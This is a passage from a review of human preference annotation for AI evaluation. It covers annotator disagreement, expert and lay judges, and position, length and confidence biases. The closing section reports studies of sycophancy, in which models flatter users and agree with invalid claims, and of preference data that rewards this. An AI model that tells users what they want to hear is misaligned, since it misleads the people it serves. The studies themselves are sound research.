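The same study found that the choice of responses can hide disagreement. Language models mostly wrote answers that expressed secular values and emphasized autonomy. Only 15% of sets of four answers sampled from one model included at least one that expressed traditional values. When struggling with a loss, some people may want a reply that affirms their faith and others a secular one. If both candidate replies are secular, annotators can agree perfectly even though they differ on this. Asking the model to write four responses with diverse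 values raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60%. Zhang, Milli and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries.

### Majority label or distribution

Researchers disagree about whether to combine the labels on each pair into a majority choice or keep the whole distribution. A majority vote reduces the effect of independent errors and gives developers a clear target when a system has to give everyone the same answer.

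Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that combining annotators' ratings throws away real differences in preference. They trained a reward model on combined HelpSteer2 ratings and measured the gap between its scores for the two responses in each pair. The average gap was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner, and still 1.34 when some strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. Training on every individual label didn't solve the problem. A model that predicts a range of scores for each response was better at telling divisive pairs from pairs on which people agreed. The researchers also found that LLM judges pick clear winners when people are split, which can penalise a system for refusing an unsafe request or asking what an ambiguous one means.

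PRISM shows how choosing a single winner can leave many people dissatisfied. Kirk and colleagues estimated how often Americans would choose each model over three random alternatives, and even the most popular model was chosen only 45% of the time. In another simulation, groups of 100 people chose one model for the whole US sample. On average, all-white groups chose at least as well for the population as representative groups did, but their choices left non-white participants worse off. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend reporting individual disagreements before deciding how to combine them.

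Ghafouri and colleagues object that both approaches assume that annotators had preferences. A 70–30 split may look like a difference in values when many of the annotators were guessing. Keeping the distribution would then preserve noise.

The best way to handle disagreement depends on its cause. If a factual question has a correct answer, it makes little sense to preserve votes for the wrong one, although an expert may need to check that the majority is right. If the prompt was ambiguous, the evaluator can rewrite it or accept a response that asks for clarification. Keeping the distribution of votes is most useful when annotators who disagree each make the same choice again on repeated pairs. If their choices change, it may be better to record a tie or collect more labels.

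When evaluators publish only majority labels, no one else can draw these distinctions. Keeping each label with an anonymous annotator number takes almost no extra work, and readers can still calculate the majority. Measuring the distribution of preferences costs more because it requires many annotators per prompt. If 70% of the pool prefers response A, a majority of three annotators will choose B 22% of the time. Even when ten annotators split seven to three in favor of A, the 95% interval for the share of the pool that prefers A runs from about 40% to 89%. Community Alignment has at least ten annotators for 2,582 of its prompts, which is enough to look for patterns across prompts but not to measure the split on any one of them precisely.

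## Expert and lay annotators

When annotators disagree about two responses, whether an expert can help depends on what the expert knows. A pharmacist comparing two answers about a drug interaction knows the subject, and a novelist comparing two stories is skilled at writing them. A crowd worker who has studied the guidelines and judged fifty practice pairs may have neither the subject knowledge nor the writing skill, but has been trained in the annotation task.

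Studies use the word "expert" for all of these people, sometimes with little justification. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* counts its annotators as experts because most of them were graduate students. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) uses a stricter design, in which experts judge answers to randomly assigned computer science questions, to questions from their own specialities, and to questions they wrote themselves. The person who wrote a question knows what they wanted to find out, while other specialists have to guess.

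Training in the task can change what annotators pay attention to. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), annotators gave written reasons for their choices, and they mentioned length in 38% of the reasons for code and 31% for general prompts. The researchers suspect the difference arose because their guidelines required code annotators to check for enough explanatory comments. But annotators may also mention length more often when judging code, regardless of the guidelines.

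### Tasks with a correct answer

An evaluator can use problems with known solutions to test whether experts choose better than lay annotators, and not just differently. In *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments* (Marcoci, Webb and colleagues, 2023), participants chose the better justified of two written arguments. Teams had written the arguments to support their answers to logic, probability and other puzzles, so the researchers could check which argument supported the more accurate answer. The lay participants were 218 crowd workers, and the experts were six people with postgraduate training in logic or the psychology of reasoning, all of whom had taught and graded logic.

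On the nine problems that both groups judged, the experts chose the argument for the more accurate answer 76% of the time, and the crowd workers did so 66% of the time. The experts also agreed with each other more often, on 81% of pairs compared with 71%, though the crowd workers' agreement figure includes eight more problems.

The experts' advantage varied greatly between problems. On syllogisms, they were right 92% of the time, compared with 77% for the crowd workers. On a visual pattern puzzle, the crowd workers did slightly better, with 98% correct compared with the experts' 93%. On a probability puzzle that hardly any team had solved, the experts were right only 44% of the time, compared with 52% for the crowd workers.

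Crowd workers preferred an argument from a team of 21 to one from a team of five 82% of the time, and experts did so 85% of the time. So the crowd workers were almost as good as the experts at recognising whatever made the larger teams' arguments look better. The experts were mainly better at noticing which argument led to the right answer.

Adding more crowd workers per pair would probably not close this gap. If each worker is right 66% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 73% of the time, which is close to a single expert's accuracy. But workers with independent errors would agree on only 55% of pairs, and the actual workers agreed on 71%, so they probably made many of the same mistakes, which a majority vote can't remove. This comparison is rough because the agreement rate includes pairs in which both answers were equally accurate. Some of the choices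 counted as errors may also have been reasonable, since a careful argument can reach a wrong answer.

Running the code can make up for some of the difference in knowledge between expert and lay annotators. Visitors to the site behind *BigCodeArena* (2025) could run both programs before voting. Two programmers with more than five years' experience then judged 470 of the same conversations without seeing the original votes. One agreed with the visitors on 80.4% of them and the other on 86.0%, while the two programmers agreed with each other on 83.2%. A visitor's vote therefore predicted one programmer's choice about as well as the other programmer's vote did. But running a program doesn't reveal whether it is insecure or hard to maintain, so this result may not extend to professional code review.

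Experts can also agree on the winner without agreeing on what is wrong with the loser. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced and an expert evaluator each compared 70 pairs of answers to questions about drug treatment, one by a physician and one by a chatbot. Between them, they chose the physician's answer in 207 of 210 comparisons. They then marked the answers that contained factual errors:

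| Evaluator | Chatbot answers with errors | Physician answers with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 32 of 70 | 4 of 70 |
| Advanced | 23 of 70 | 5 of 70 |
| Expert | 39 of 70 | 12 of 70 |

Krippendorff's alpha was 0.943 for the choices and 0.486 for the errors. The high alpha is consistent with coding the choices under two equally common labels, such as "left" and "right". Coded as "physician" and "chatbot", the same choices would give an alpha of about zero. The evaluators agreed almost completely on which response was better, but the comparison was easy. The choice of annotator would matter much more for correcting the chatbot's errors. However, with only one person at each level of experience, the differences may be personal and not due to experience.

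Lay people may not notice medical errors. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants who didn't know the source of an answer rated inaccurate AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers. They rated answers instead of choosing between them, but a forced choice wouldn't have given them the medical knowledge they lacked.

In *StudentBench* (2026), experts compared practice material from AI tutors for a graduate admissions test, and the researchers counted how often students disputed the tutors' material. In the quantitative section, tutors that the experts ranked higher for accurate examples drew fewer disputes, with a rank correlation of 0.90. In the verbal section the correlation was 0.41, which could easily be due to chance with only 12 tutors. The quantitative result shows that the experts could identify material that students would challenge, but it does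 not show that students learned more from the tutors the experts preferred.

### Experts and Arena visitors

*Chatbot Arena* (2024) tested its visitors' votes in a similar way. Two graduate students judged 160 contests from each of two model pairings without seeing the models' names. They had to check facts with a search engine or other sources, and spent three to five minutes on each contest. Because the prompts covered all sorts of subjects, the students differed from ordinary visitors mainly in the time and care they took.

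| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Visitors and student 1 | Visitors and student 2 | The two students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

The developers conclude that the votes are of decent quality. But GPT-4-Turbo won most of these contests, which raises agreement even between people who judge individual answers differently. Its win rate was 76% to 81% among visitors and 83% to 89% among the students. A visitor and a student who picked it at these rates without considering the answers would agree on 67% to 75% of contests. The observed agreement was only slightly higher, and in one case slightly lower. This calculation ignores ties, but it suggests that the check supports the overall result much more strongly than it supports individual votes.

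The developers attribute the students' lower agreement with visitors mostly to visitors overlooking factual errors. That would also explain why GPT-4-Turbo's lead was smaller among visitors, since random mistakes move a win rate towards 50%. But the visitors had written the prompts, so some may have disagreed with the students because the other answer was closer to what they wanted, which the students couldn't know.

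### Fiction

When no answer is correct, the annotators' expertise can change which response wins. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared human and AI imitations of 50 well-known authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. The 28 human writers came from leading American creative-writing programmes. They and the AI models wrote up to 450 words from the same instructions, which came with 20 sample excerpts and a description of the author's style.

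The same 28 writers then served as expert readers, chosen here as experts in the craft, though nobody judged their own writing. The lay readers were 516 college-educated people. For each judgment, readers chose between one human and one AI excerpt without knowing which was which, and the software randomised the order and the sides. Readers saw only the two excerpts when judging writing quality, but also saw a passage by the original author when judging style. They explained every choice in two or three sentences. The study collected 10,920 judgments.

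In one condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all released in 2024, wrote from the prompt alone. In the other, the researchers trained 30 copies of GPT-4o, each on the complete works of a different living author.

| AI text and question | Experts: odds ratio | Experts choosing AI | Experts: kappa | General readers: odds ratio | General readers choosing AI | General readers: kappa |
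|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 |
| Prompted, style | 0.16 | 29% | 0.58 | 1.06 | 51% | 0.10 |
| Trained on the author, quality | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |
| Trained on the author, style | 8.16 | 74% | 0.54 | 16.65 | 80% | 0.26 |

The odds ratios make the preferences look stronger than they were. Chakrabarty and colleagues divide the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. In a forced choice between two excerpts, this gives the square of the ordinary odds. An odds ratio of 0.13 means odds of about 0.36, so the experts chose the AI excerpt about 27% of the time. Someone who read 0.13 as ordinary odds would think they chose it only 12% of the time.

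With prompted text, experts preferred the human writing and general readers preferred the AI's, so a developer's conclusion about which was better would have depended on which group it hired. Judging by the kappas, the experts shared a fairly consistent standard. Two general readers agreed on quality only about 55% of the time, so one reader's choice was almost no help in predicting another's. Their average preference for the AI text was still clear because there were so many of them.

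The experts may have disliked the same features that an AI-text detector picks up. The detector identified 97% of the prompted excerpts as machine-written, and the experts were much less likely to choose excerpts with high detector scores. General readers showed no such aversion. Clichés accounted for about a sixth of the link between the detector's scores and the experts' choices. After the AI models were trained on the author's works, the detector identified only 3% of their excerpts, and the experts narrowly preferred these excerpts on quality.

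*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) also finds that lay and expert readers value different qualities in a text. One group, mostly lay people, gave more weight to readability and varied vocabulary, and the other, mostly experts, to how a text develops its themes and to expressive style. Prompted AI text may do well on the first set of qualities and badly on the second.

Because the expert readers belonged to the same group as the human writers, they may have favoured the kind of prose that creative-writing programmes teach. They later preferred AI text, so loyalty to human writers alone is unlikely to explain their earlier choices. The change also shows that an expert's preference for human writing can depend on which AI system it is compared with.

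The measured gap between experts and general readers depends on how researchers combine their choices. In the individual judgments on quality, general readers chose AI text about 30 points more often than experts before the extra training and 12 points more often after it. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), a companion study that used the majority vote on each pair, reports a gap of 38.7 points before and 6.7 after. It finds no significant difference between the groups after training, although the individual judgments do show one. Reducing many judgments to one majority label per pair leaves much less data for detecting a difference.

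### Two pools judging the same pairs

Most preference data can't show whether experts would have chosen differently, because only one kind of annotator judged each pair. MultiPref, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues used to study divergent preferences, is an exception. Two crowd workers and two screened experts in the relevant subject judged each of its 10,461 pairs of responses from six models.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used these labels to compare the two pools. With only two people in each pool, there is no majority when they disagree, so Jha focused on the 2,885 comparisons in which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers. The pools gave different labels on 23.6% of these comparisons, including 9.2% on which they chose opposite winners. In the other disagreements between the pools, one pool declared a tie.

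Ordinary errors could explain why the expert and lay pools pick opposite winners on about one pair in eleven, so this figure alone doesn't show that expertise reverses labels. Suppose two annotators from each pool judge every pair, and all of them are equally skilled, pick the better response 82% of the time and make errors independently. Two annotators in the same pool will sometimes make the same mistake, so the pools will pick opposite winners on about 9% of the pairs where both are unanimous.

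A comparison between two knowledgeable groups supports this reading. Jha also examined 246 MT-Bench cases in which the benchmark's authors agreed among themselves and so did the experts they had recruited. The two groups chose opposite winners in 8.5% of these cases, almost the same rate as between the MultiPref experts and crowd workers.

Jha could get a better baseline from the MultiPref labels by forming two mixed teams, each with one expert and one crowd worker, and counting how often the teams reached opposite unanimous verdicts. If they did so as often as the expert and crowd pools, expertise would not explain the reversals. The two groups may still differ somewhat, since the three LLM judges Jha tested agreed slightly more with the crowd workers than with the experts.

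Jha also reports that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of all comparisons. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as disagreement, because the labels also record how strong each preference was. Consider 100 made-up comparisons:

- Both experts choose the same winner with the same strength in 30.
- They choose the same winner with different strengths in 16.
- Both declare a tie in 4.
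- Only one declares a tie in 30.
- They choose opposite winners in 20.

The experts disagree on 66% of comparisons if differences in strength of preference count, on 50% if only the choice of A, B or a tie counts, and on 20% if only opposite winners count. Jha's rules for settling split votes distinguish only A, B and a tie, which suggests that the 50.1% figure was calculated without counting differences in strength. Many of those disagreements may therefore be between a tie and a slight preference.

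The rule for settling split votes matters even more. The pools named opposite winners on 2.5% of all comparisons when Jha counted every split as a tie, and on 29.8% when a split between A and B counted as a vote for A.

### Why the ranking stayed the same

The experts and crowd workers ranked the six MultiPref models in the same order. Each model's score is an average over thousands of comparisons, so disagreements between the two groups that help a model in some comparisons can cancel out those that hurt it in others. Switching groups changed the models' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9.

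Two neighbouring models swap places only if the difference between their shifts favours the lower-ranked model and exceeds the gap between them. That difference has a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. The gaps between successive models in the ranking of six were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. Jha estimates that the pair 0.8 points apart had a 38% chance of swapping, but they did not swap.

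Models on a longer leaderboard are closer together. If ten models were spread evenly over the same range of about 20 points, the gaps would be 2.2 points and each neighbouring pair would have a 19.5% chance of swapping. If the nine pairs swap independently, the chance that none of them swaps is 0.805⁹, or 14%, so there is an 86% chance that changing pools would alter the ranking.

This estimate is less secure than it looks. Jha supports it by noting that the same method gives 28% for six models, exactly how often the ranking changed when he repeatedly resampled the real comparisons. But the method gives 28% only if the six models are evenly spaced. With the real gaps, it gives about 61%. Resampling also measures only how much the result depends on which comparisons were in the dataset, not what would happen if new pools produced new shifts.

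Some of the measured shift must also be due to chance. Each model appears in about 3,500 comparisons, so win rates from two groups in the same pool could differ by up to about a percentage point. A change in the ranking could also be as minor as two neighbouring models swapping places. The 86% is therefore evidence that close rankings are fragile, not a measure of the effect of expertise.

### When the user is the authority

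For some qualities, the person who receives a response knows things that no outside expert can. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) studied 200 conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. Three communication experts and a varying number of crowd workers rated the support on 21 qualities, such as whether it offered practical advice or would make the person feel understood.

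The experts agreed with each other fairly well, with a median weighted kappa of 0.58. Agreement between the crowd workers and the experts was lower, with a median of 0.33. The crowd workers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 qualities, and sometimes missed distinctions that the experts noticed. For example, the experts took "Yea, we all wish things were different" as dismissive, but one crowd worker thought it validated the other person's emotions.

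In one of the four sets of conversations, the crowd workers had an hour's training, but they still agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with each other. Even on the fairly simple question of whether a reply explored the person's feelings, kappa was 0.51 between crowd workers and experts, compared with about 0.76 between experts.

For six of the qualities, the people seeking support had also rated how they felt. The experts were more consistent than the crowd workers, but their ratings agreed less with these self-reports (median kappa of 0.11, against 0.33 for the crowd workers).

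Kumar and colleagues offer politeness as another explanation for the crowd workers' result. Both the crowd workers and the support seekers may have rated replies generously, which would make their scores similar even if they disagreed about which replies were better. A forced choice between two replies would remove this shared leniency. If the crowd workers still matched the support seekers better, that would be much stronger evidence that they understood what the support seekers wanted.

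Recipients of a reply can say whether it made them feel understood, but they probably can't judge whether its advice is safe.

### Why experts disagree with each other

Expert annotators can still disagree. The professionals who graded work for GDPval agreed on about 71% of comparisons, even with half points for ties. Recent studies point to several causes of disagreement, some easier to fix than others.

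Missing information is one of the easier causes of disagreement to address. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers to health questions, includes 60,896 yes-or-no judgments by 186 physicians on whether an answer meets a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when a prompt lacked context or was ambiguous as when it involved no uncertainty. The odds were no higher when the medical evidence itself was uncertain. Supplying the patient's age or current medication might prevent some disagreements, though missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

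Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variance in the labels. The criterion explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% was unexplained. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute this remainder to physicians reacting differently to particular cases and to inconsistency within each physician, but it also includes real differences in whether answers met a criterion. Two physicians disagreed about the same case roughly 22% of the time, which implies that disagreement made up about 61% of the total variance. Strictness then accounts for only about 4% of the disagreement, so replacing the strictest or most lenient physicians would hardly reduce it.

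Experts may also disagree about what makes a good response. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists attended a 90-minute training session and then rated 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. On eight qualities, real differences between the replies accounted for only 9% to 30% of the variance in a single psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies on suicide than about replies on attention disorders.

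In interviews, the psychiatrists described different priorities. The first began by asking whether a reply could hurt someone. The second cared most about whether it would lead the person to seek help. The third emphasised cultural context and wanted the AI to state explicitly that it was not a professional. The third psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies 2 out of 5 for how well they explained the AI's limits, while the first gave scores of 3, 4 and 5.

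A forced choice would have hidden this disagreement, because someone who gives almost every reply a 2 must still choose one reply from each pair. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such ratings produces a compromise that no psychiatrist would endorse. That seems right for the question about the AI's limits, where the psychiatrists wanted different things. It is less clearly right for the other qualities, because with only three raters, differences in clinical philosophy are hard to separate from ordinary differences in how people use a scale.

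Some qualities are also harder for experts to judge than others, and a single agreement rate would hide these differences. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 emotional-support replies. Their kappa was 0.80 for how far a reply soothed the user, 0.69 for how far it reframed the problem, and 0.40 for how far it endorsed the user's view.

Experts can struggle to explain their standards or to apply them consistently. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) studied nine specialists who had scored business proposals. A small language model that was given each expert's professional background became worse at predicting the scores of seven of the nine when it was also given their written criteria. The criteria may have been incomplete, or the model may have been unable to use them. When the experts rescored some proposals three months later, only 37.5%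 of the scores were unchanged, and the rest moved by one point. These percentages could come from as few as eight scores, so they are weak evidence of how often experts change their minds.

### Choosing the pool

Expertise tends to raise agreement when experts share a standard that lay people lack, as in logic and fiction. It makes less difference when anyone can see the result, as with code that visitors can run. It may not help when experts have competing standards, as in psychiatry. High agreement among experts is therefore a good reason to hire them only if their standard is the one the evaluator wants to apply.

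Evaluating factual accuracy, medical safety or the validity of an argument requires people who can detect the errors. Domain experts are the obvious choice, though careful fact-checking may be enough for simple questions. Who should judge the quality of literary prose depends on the purpose. A literary magazine might want to know what trained writers prefer, while a company selling popular fiction should ask its readers. The best judges of tone, clarity and whether a response met the user's need are usually the users themselves, or people like them. For example, an evaluator who wants code that beginners can follow should ask beginners. Even experts can lack a standard for some choices. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) had 73 software specialists choose between solutions to the same problem that differed in style, such as the number of comments.

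Cost can make it attractive to use both experts and general readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid their experts $7.50 per judgment of quality and their general readers about $15 an hour. If a comparison takes a general reader five minutes, six general readers cost as much as one expert. The six are more useful than the expert for learning what general readers like, but recruiting more general readers would not have revealed that the experts preferred the human text.

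A common compromise is to have lay annotators judge everything and send only their disagreements to an expert. But if the lay annotators all miss the same factual error, the expert will never see that pair. The pairs that do reach the expert may also be the ones on which experts disagree. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that experts labelling texts agreed with each other 93% of the time on texts that language models labelled consistently, but only 60% of the time on those on which the models disagreed. Agreement among other annotators fell similarly.

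An evaluator can reduce both problems by also sending experts a random sample of the pairs that lay annotators agreed on, and by having at least two experts judge each disputed pair. If the experts often disagree with the unanimous lay judgments, the evaluator needs experts for the whole task. If they mostly agree with those judgments but disagree with each other on the disputed pairs, hiring more experts may add little.

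## Biases in what people choose

In evaluations of AI responses, a bias is an influence on people's choices that the evaluator did not intend to measure, so whether an influence is a bias depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Annotators who choose an explanation of why the sea is salty for its length are biased if it is longer because it repeats itself, but the extra length may be a merit if it comes from also explaining evaporation. Bullet points help someone follow a recipe but are out of place in a letter of condolence. So a finding that people usually choose longer or more heavily formatted responses doesn't establish a bias. To establish one, researchers have to change the feature while leaving the content alone, or compare people's choices with a careful check of the content.

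### Position and order

Position bias is the easiest to identify, because appearing on the left of the screen can't make a response better. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports a recent case. From March 2026, Arena turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. Users could skip the vote, and Arena counted only votes that picked a winner. The model on the left had an advantage in these votes, perhaps because some users had come for a conversation and clicked the first answer to continue it.

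In May 2026, Arena began correcting for this with an extra term in the Bradley-Terry model. If b is the advantage of being on the left, then

P(left chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u_left − u_right + b))).

If b = 0.2, the left-hand model would win 55% of comparisons between equally good models. When evaluators randomise the sides, the term matters mostly for models that happened to appear more often on one side. Like randomisation, the term corrects the models' scores but not the individual labels.

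Arena also found a bias in the same votes toward models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for this too, although some of the advantage may be deserved, since an answer that keeps the same tone and terminology can be easier to follow.

A preference for one side can come from how people perceive the options or from a habit of answering a certain way. In the experiment on tilted patches by Linares and colleagues, the biases in perception were about three times as large as the biases in answering. An annotator might similarly read the first response with more attention, or find the left button easier to reach. Balancing the sides deals with both kinds of bias. The order should also be unpredictable, because Linares and colleagues cite experiments in which some people tended to repeat their previous choice and others tended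 to switch. If the better response alternated between left and right, an annotator who always switched would choose it either every time or never.

### Length and formatting

The best-known evidence on how length affects people's choices comes from Arena's votes. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, first posted on LMSYS's blog in August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang asked why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. When they adjusted the scores for length and formatting, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Arena still uses this method.

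The method adds four terms to the Bradley-Terry model, for differences in length and in the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. For length, the difference is

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B).

Dividing by the total makes the difference relative. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens (words or parts of words) give a z of only 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. The log-odds that A wins become

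u_A − u_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄,

where each γ measures how strongly voters respond to one feature. The program fits the γs and the models' scores together, and the leaderboard then shows only the scores. Li and colleagues found that length had by far the largest effect.

A made-up example with length alone shows what the adjustment does. Suppose models A and B meet 1,000 times:

| Comparisons | z | A's win rate | Log-odds |
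|---|---|---|---|
| 500 with equally long answers | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 500 in which A's answer is three times as long | 0.5 | 62% | 0.49 |

A wins 56% of the comparisons overall, a lead of 42 Elo points. When the answers are equally long, the length term is 0, so u_A − u_B must also be 0. The other row then gives γ × 0.5 = 0.49, or γ = 0.98. After adjusting for length, A's win rate is 50%. On the real leaderboard, the program estimates γ from all pairs of models at once.

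But A's long answers may have been better. Suppose they included worked steps that B left out, and that readers indifferent to length would have chosen A in 58% of those 500 comparisons. A's win rate without any bias would then be 54%, so two of the six points that the adjustment removed would be bias and the other four would be quality. The votes would be the same if all six points were bias, so the regression can't distinguish the two cases. Li and colleagues acknowledge the problem and give a similar example, in which explaining the reasoning makes an answer both longer and better.

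The adjustment can also remove too little of the length effect. If models tend to write more when they get the answer wrong, voters who catch the errors will reject those long answers. This partly hides the appeal of length and makes γ too small.

Using one coefficient for all prompts is another simplification. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style affected votes on web-search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. It made unadjusted scores the default again on its search leaderboard while it studied the difference.

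Evaluators have since adjusted for other features. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended Arena's adjustment to emojis and emotional tone, though Arena warns that a positive tone may also be correlated with better answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that adjusts for loading time as well as length and formatting. Users benefit from fast answers, but speed is weak evidence of the text's quality.

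A score adjusted for style estimates which model people would choose if both wrote in the same style. Users receive answers in each model's own style, so the unadjusted score is the better guide to what they will like. A leaderboard that publishes both scores lets readers see how much of a model's lead is associated with its style.

Separate evidence shows that language models used as judges also favour long responses. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) fitted a similar regression to an LLM judge's choices and set the length difference to zero. This raised the correlation between the judge's ranking of models and Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena did not yet adjust its scores for style, so the result suggests that the judge favoured length more than human voters did, though the voters may also have been biased.

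### Confident wording

People may take a confident tone as a sign that a response is accurate. To test this, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave language models hidden instructions to answer either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or cautiously and with uncertainty. Other instructions made the language simple or complex. One group of crowd workers rated the quality of the responses from 1 to 5, another marked errors, and a third rated their assertiveness and complexity. The experiment covered 1,500 responses and about 7,200 annotations.

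A change of tone might also change how many errors a model makes, so the researchers checked 300 responses for each type of error themselves. Crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive responses. They thought the cautious responses contained more factual errors than responses written without special instructions, but the researchers found fewer. The cautious responses tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

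Assertiveness also correlated with rated quality (0.68), but this may be because good responses sound more assertive. The error counts are stronger evidence of bias because they compare the crowd workers' judgments with a separate check, though the researchers did the checking themselves and knew the hypothesis.

Annotators' overall impression of a response can also affect how they judge its specific qualities. In an earlier experiment with 900 responses, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed annotators a response to a different prompt. Annotators rightly marked these responses as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though answering the wrong prompt doesn't make a response less accurate.

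In that experiment, refusing to answer lowered the quality ratings most, and factual errors lowered them much less. All these results come from ratings, not forced choices, and from models that are now several years old. Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained, well-motivated annotators, but they did not test this suggestion.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It could arise from human feedback if people choose responses that agree with them.

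Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a bias toward agreement with the user in HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowd workers had picked the more helpful of two responses. They had GPT-4 compare the responses in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs, and used a regression to predict the human choices from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, and truthfulness also helped a response win, but no single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points.

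Agreeing with the user is sometimes right, as when a user says that Paris is the capital of France. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore recorded whether the user's claim was valid as well as how far each response agreed with it. People made the choices, but a language model graded the responses, and its judgments of inappropriate agreement matched a human majority on 92% of 299 test items.

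| Dataset | Chosen response agreed more | Both agreed equally | Chosen response agreed less | Chosen response agreed more, leaving out equal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues report the difference between the first and third columns of percentages. By that measure, the preference for agreement looks slightly stronger in HH-RLHF (10.6 percentage points) than in Arena (8.6). The last column leaves out pairs with equal agreement, and there the two datasets are practically the same. There was hardly any preference for agreement in Community Alignment, the dataset from five countries designed to offer more varied answers.

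Much of the preference for agreement was harmless. When users made valid factual claims, the difference was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Arena. Agreement is more worrying when a good response should challenge the user's claim. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the difference was 23.4 points in Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Arena's voters were mostly judging answers to their own messages, while HH-RLHF's crowd workers only had to imagine that they had written the requests. That may explain some of the contrast, but the datasets also contain different prompts and models. The differences are also not adjusted for length or other ways the agreeable responses may have been better.

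Experiments in which people talk to a model themselves give stronger evidence. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic responses 9% higher in quality than other responses, in both imagined and live conversations. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) used a forced choice in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Their 500 participants had short conversations, in random order, with three unlabelled chatbots: one that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which one they most wanted to continue talking to, 54.6% picked the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

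The published test statistic implies that the other two chatbots got about 25% and 20% of the choices. Under Luce's rule, the sycophantic chatbot would win roughly 70% of pairwise comparisons with either one. The order of the conversations made no clear difference. People who chose the sycophantic chatbot were more likely to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. In a separate study by the same researchers, people rated a sycophantic chatbot higher than a neutral one for emotional support but no higher for information.

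A preference for a sycophantic chatbot is a bias if the evaluator wants to measure the quality of advice, but not if the evaluator wants to know which chatbot people will return to.

A chatbot that agrees with people more doesn't always make them happier. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini four personas. On a benchmark in which a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the "objective" persona was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary model 59.6%, and the most sycophantic persona 8.7%. A group of about 200 people then discussed policy with the personas, and another group of about 200 used them to get feedback on emails. Each person used only one persona.

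Participants rated the objective persona as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but did not rate the sycophantic personas significantly higher than the ordinary model. People may dislike being contradicted but gain little from extra flattery, perhaps because the ordinary model already agreed with them most of the time. The tasks gave participants little chance to notice a difference in factual accuracy, so the study doesn't show that they knowingly preferred a less accurate assistant.

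One possible correction is to have someone other than the user judge the responses. That person has less of a personal stake in the answer but may not know what the user needed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest balancing the data to include enough cases where the right response disagrees with the user. Neither correction would help if the annotator believes the user's false claim.

### Errors that annotators miss

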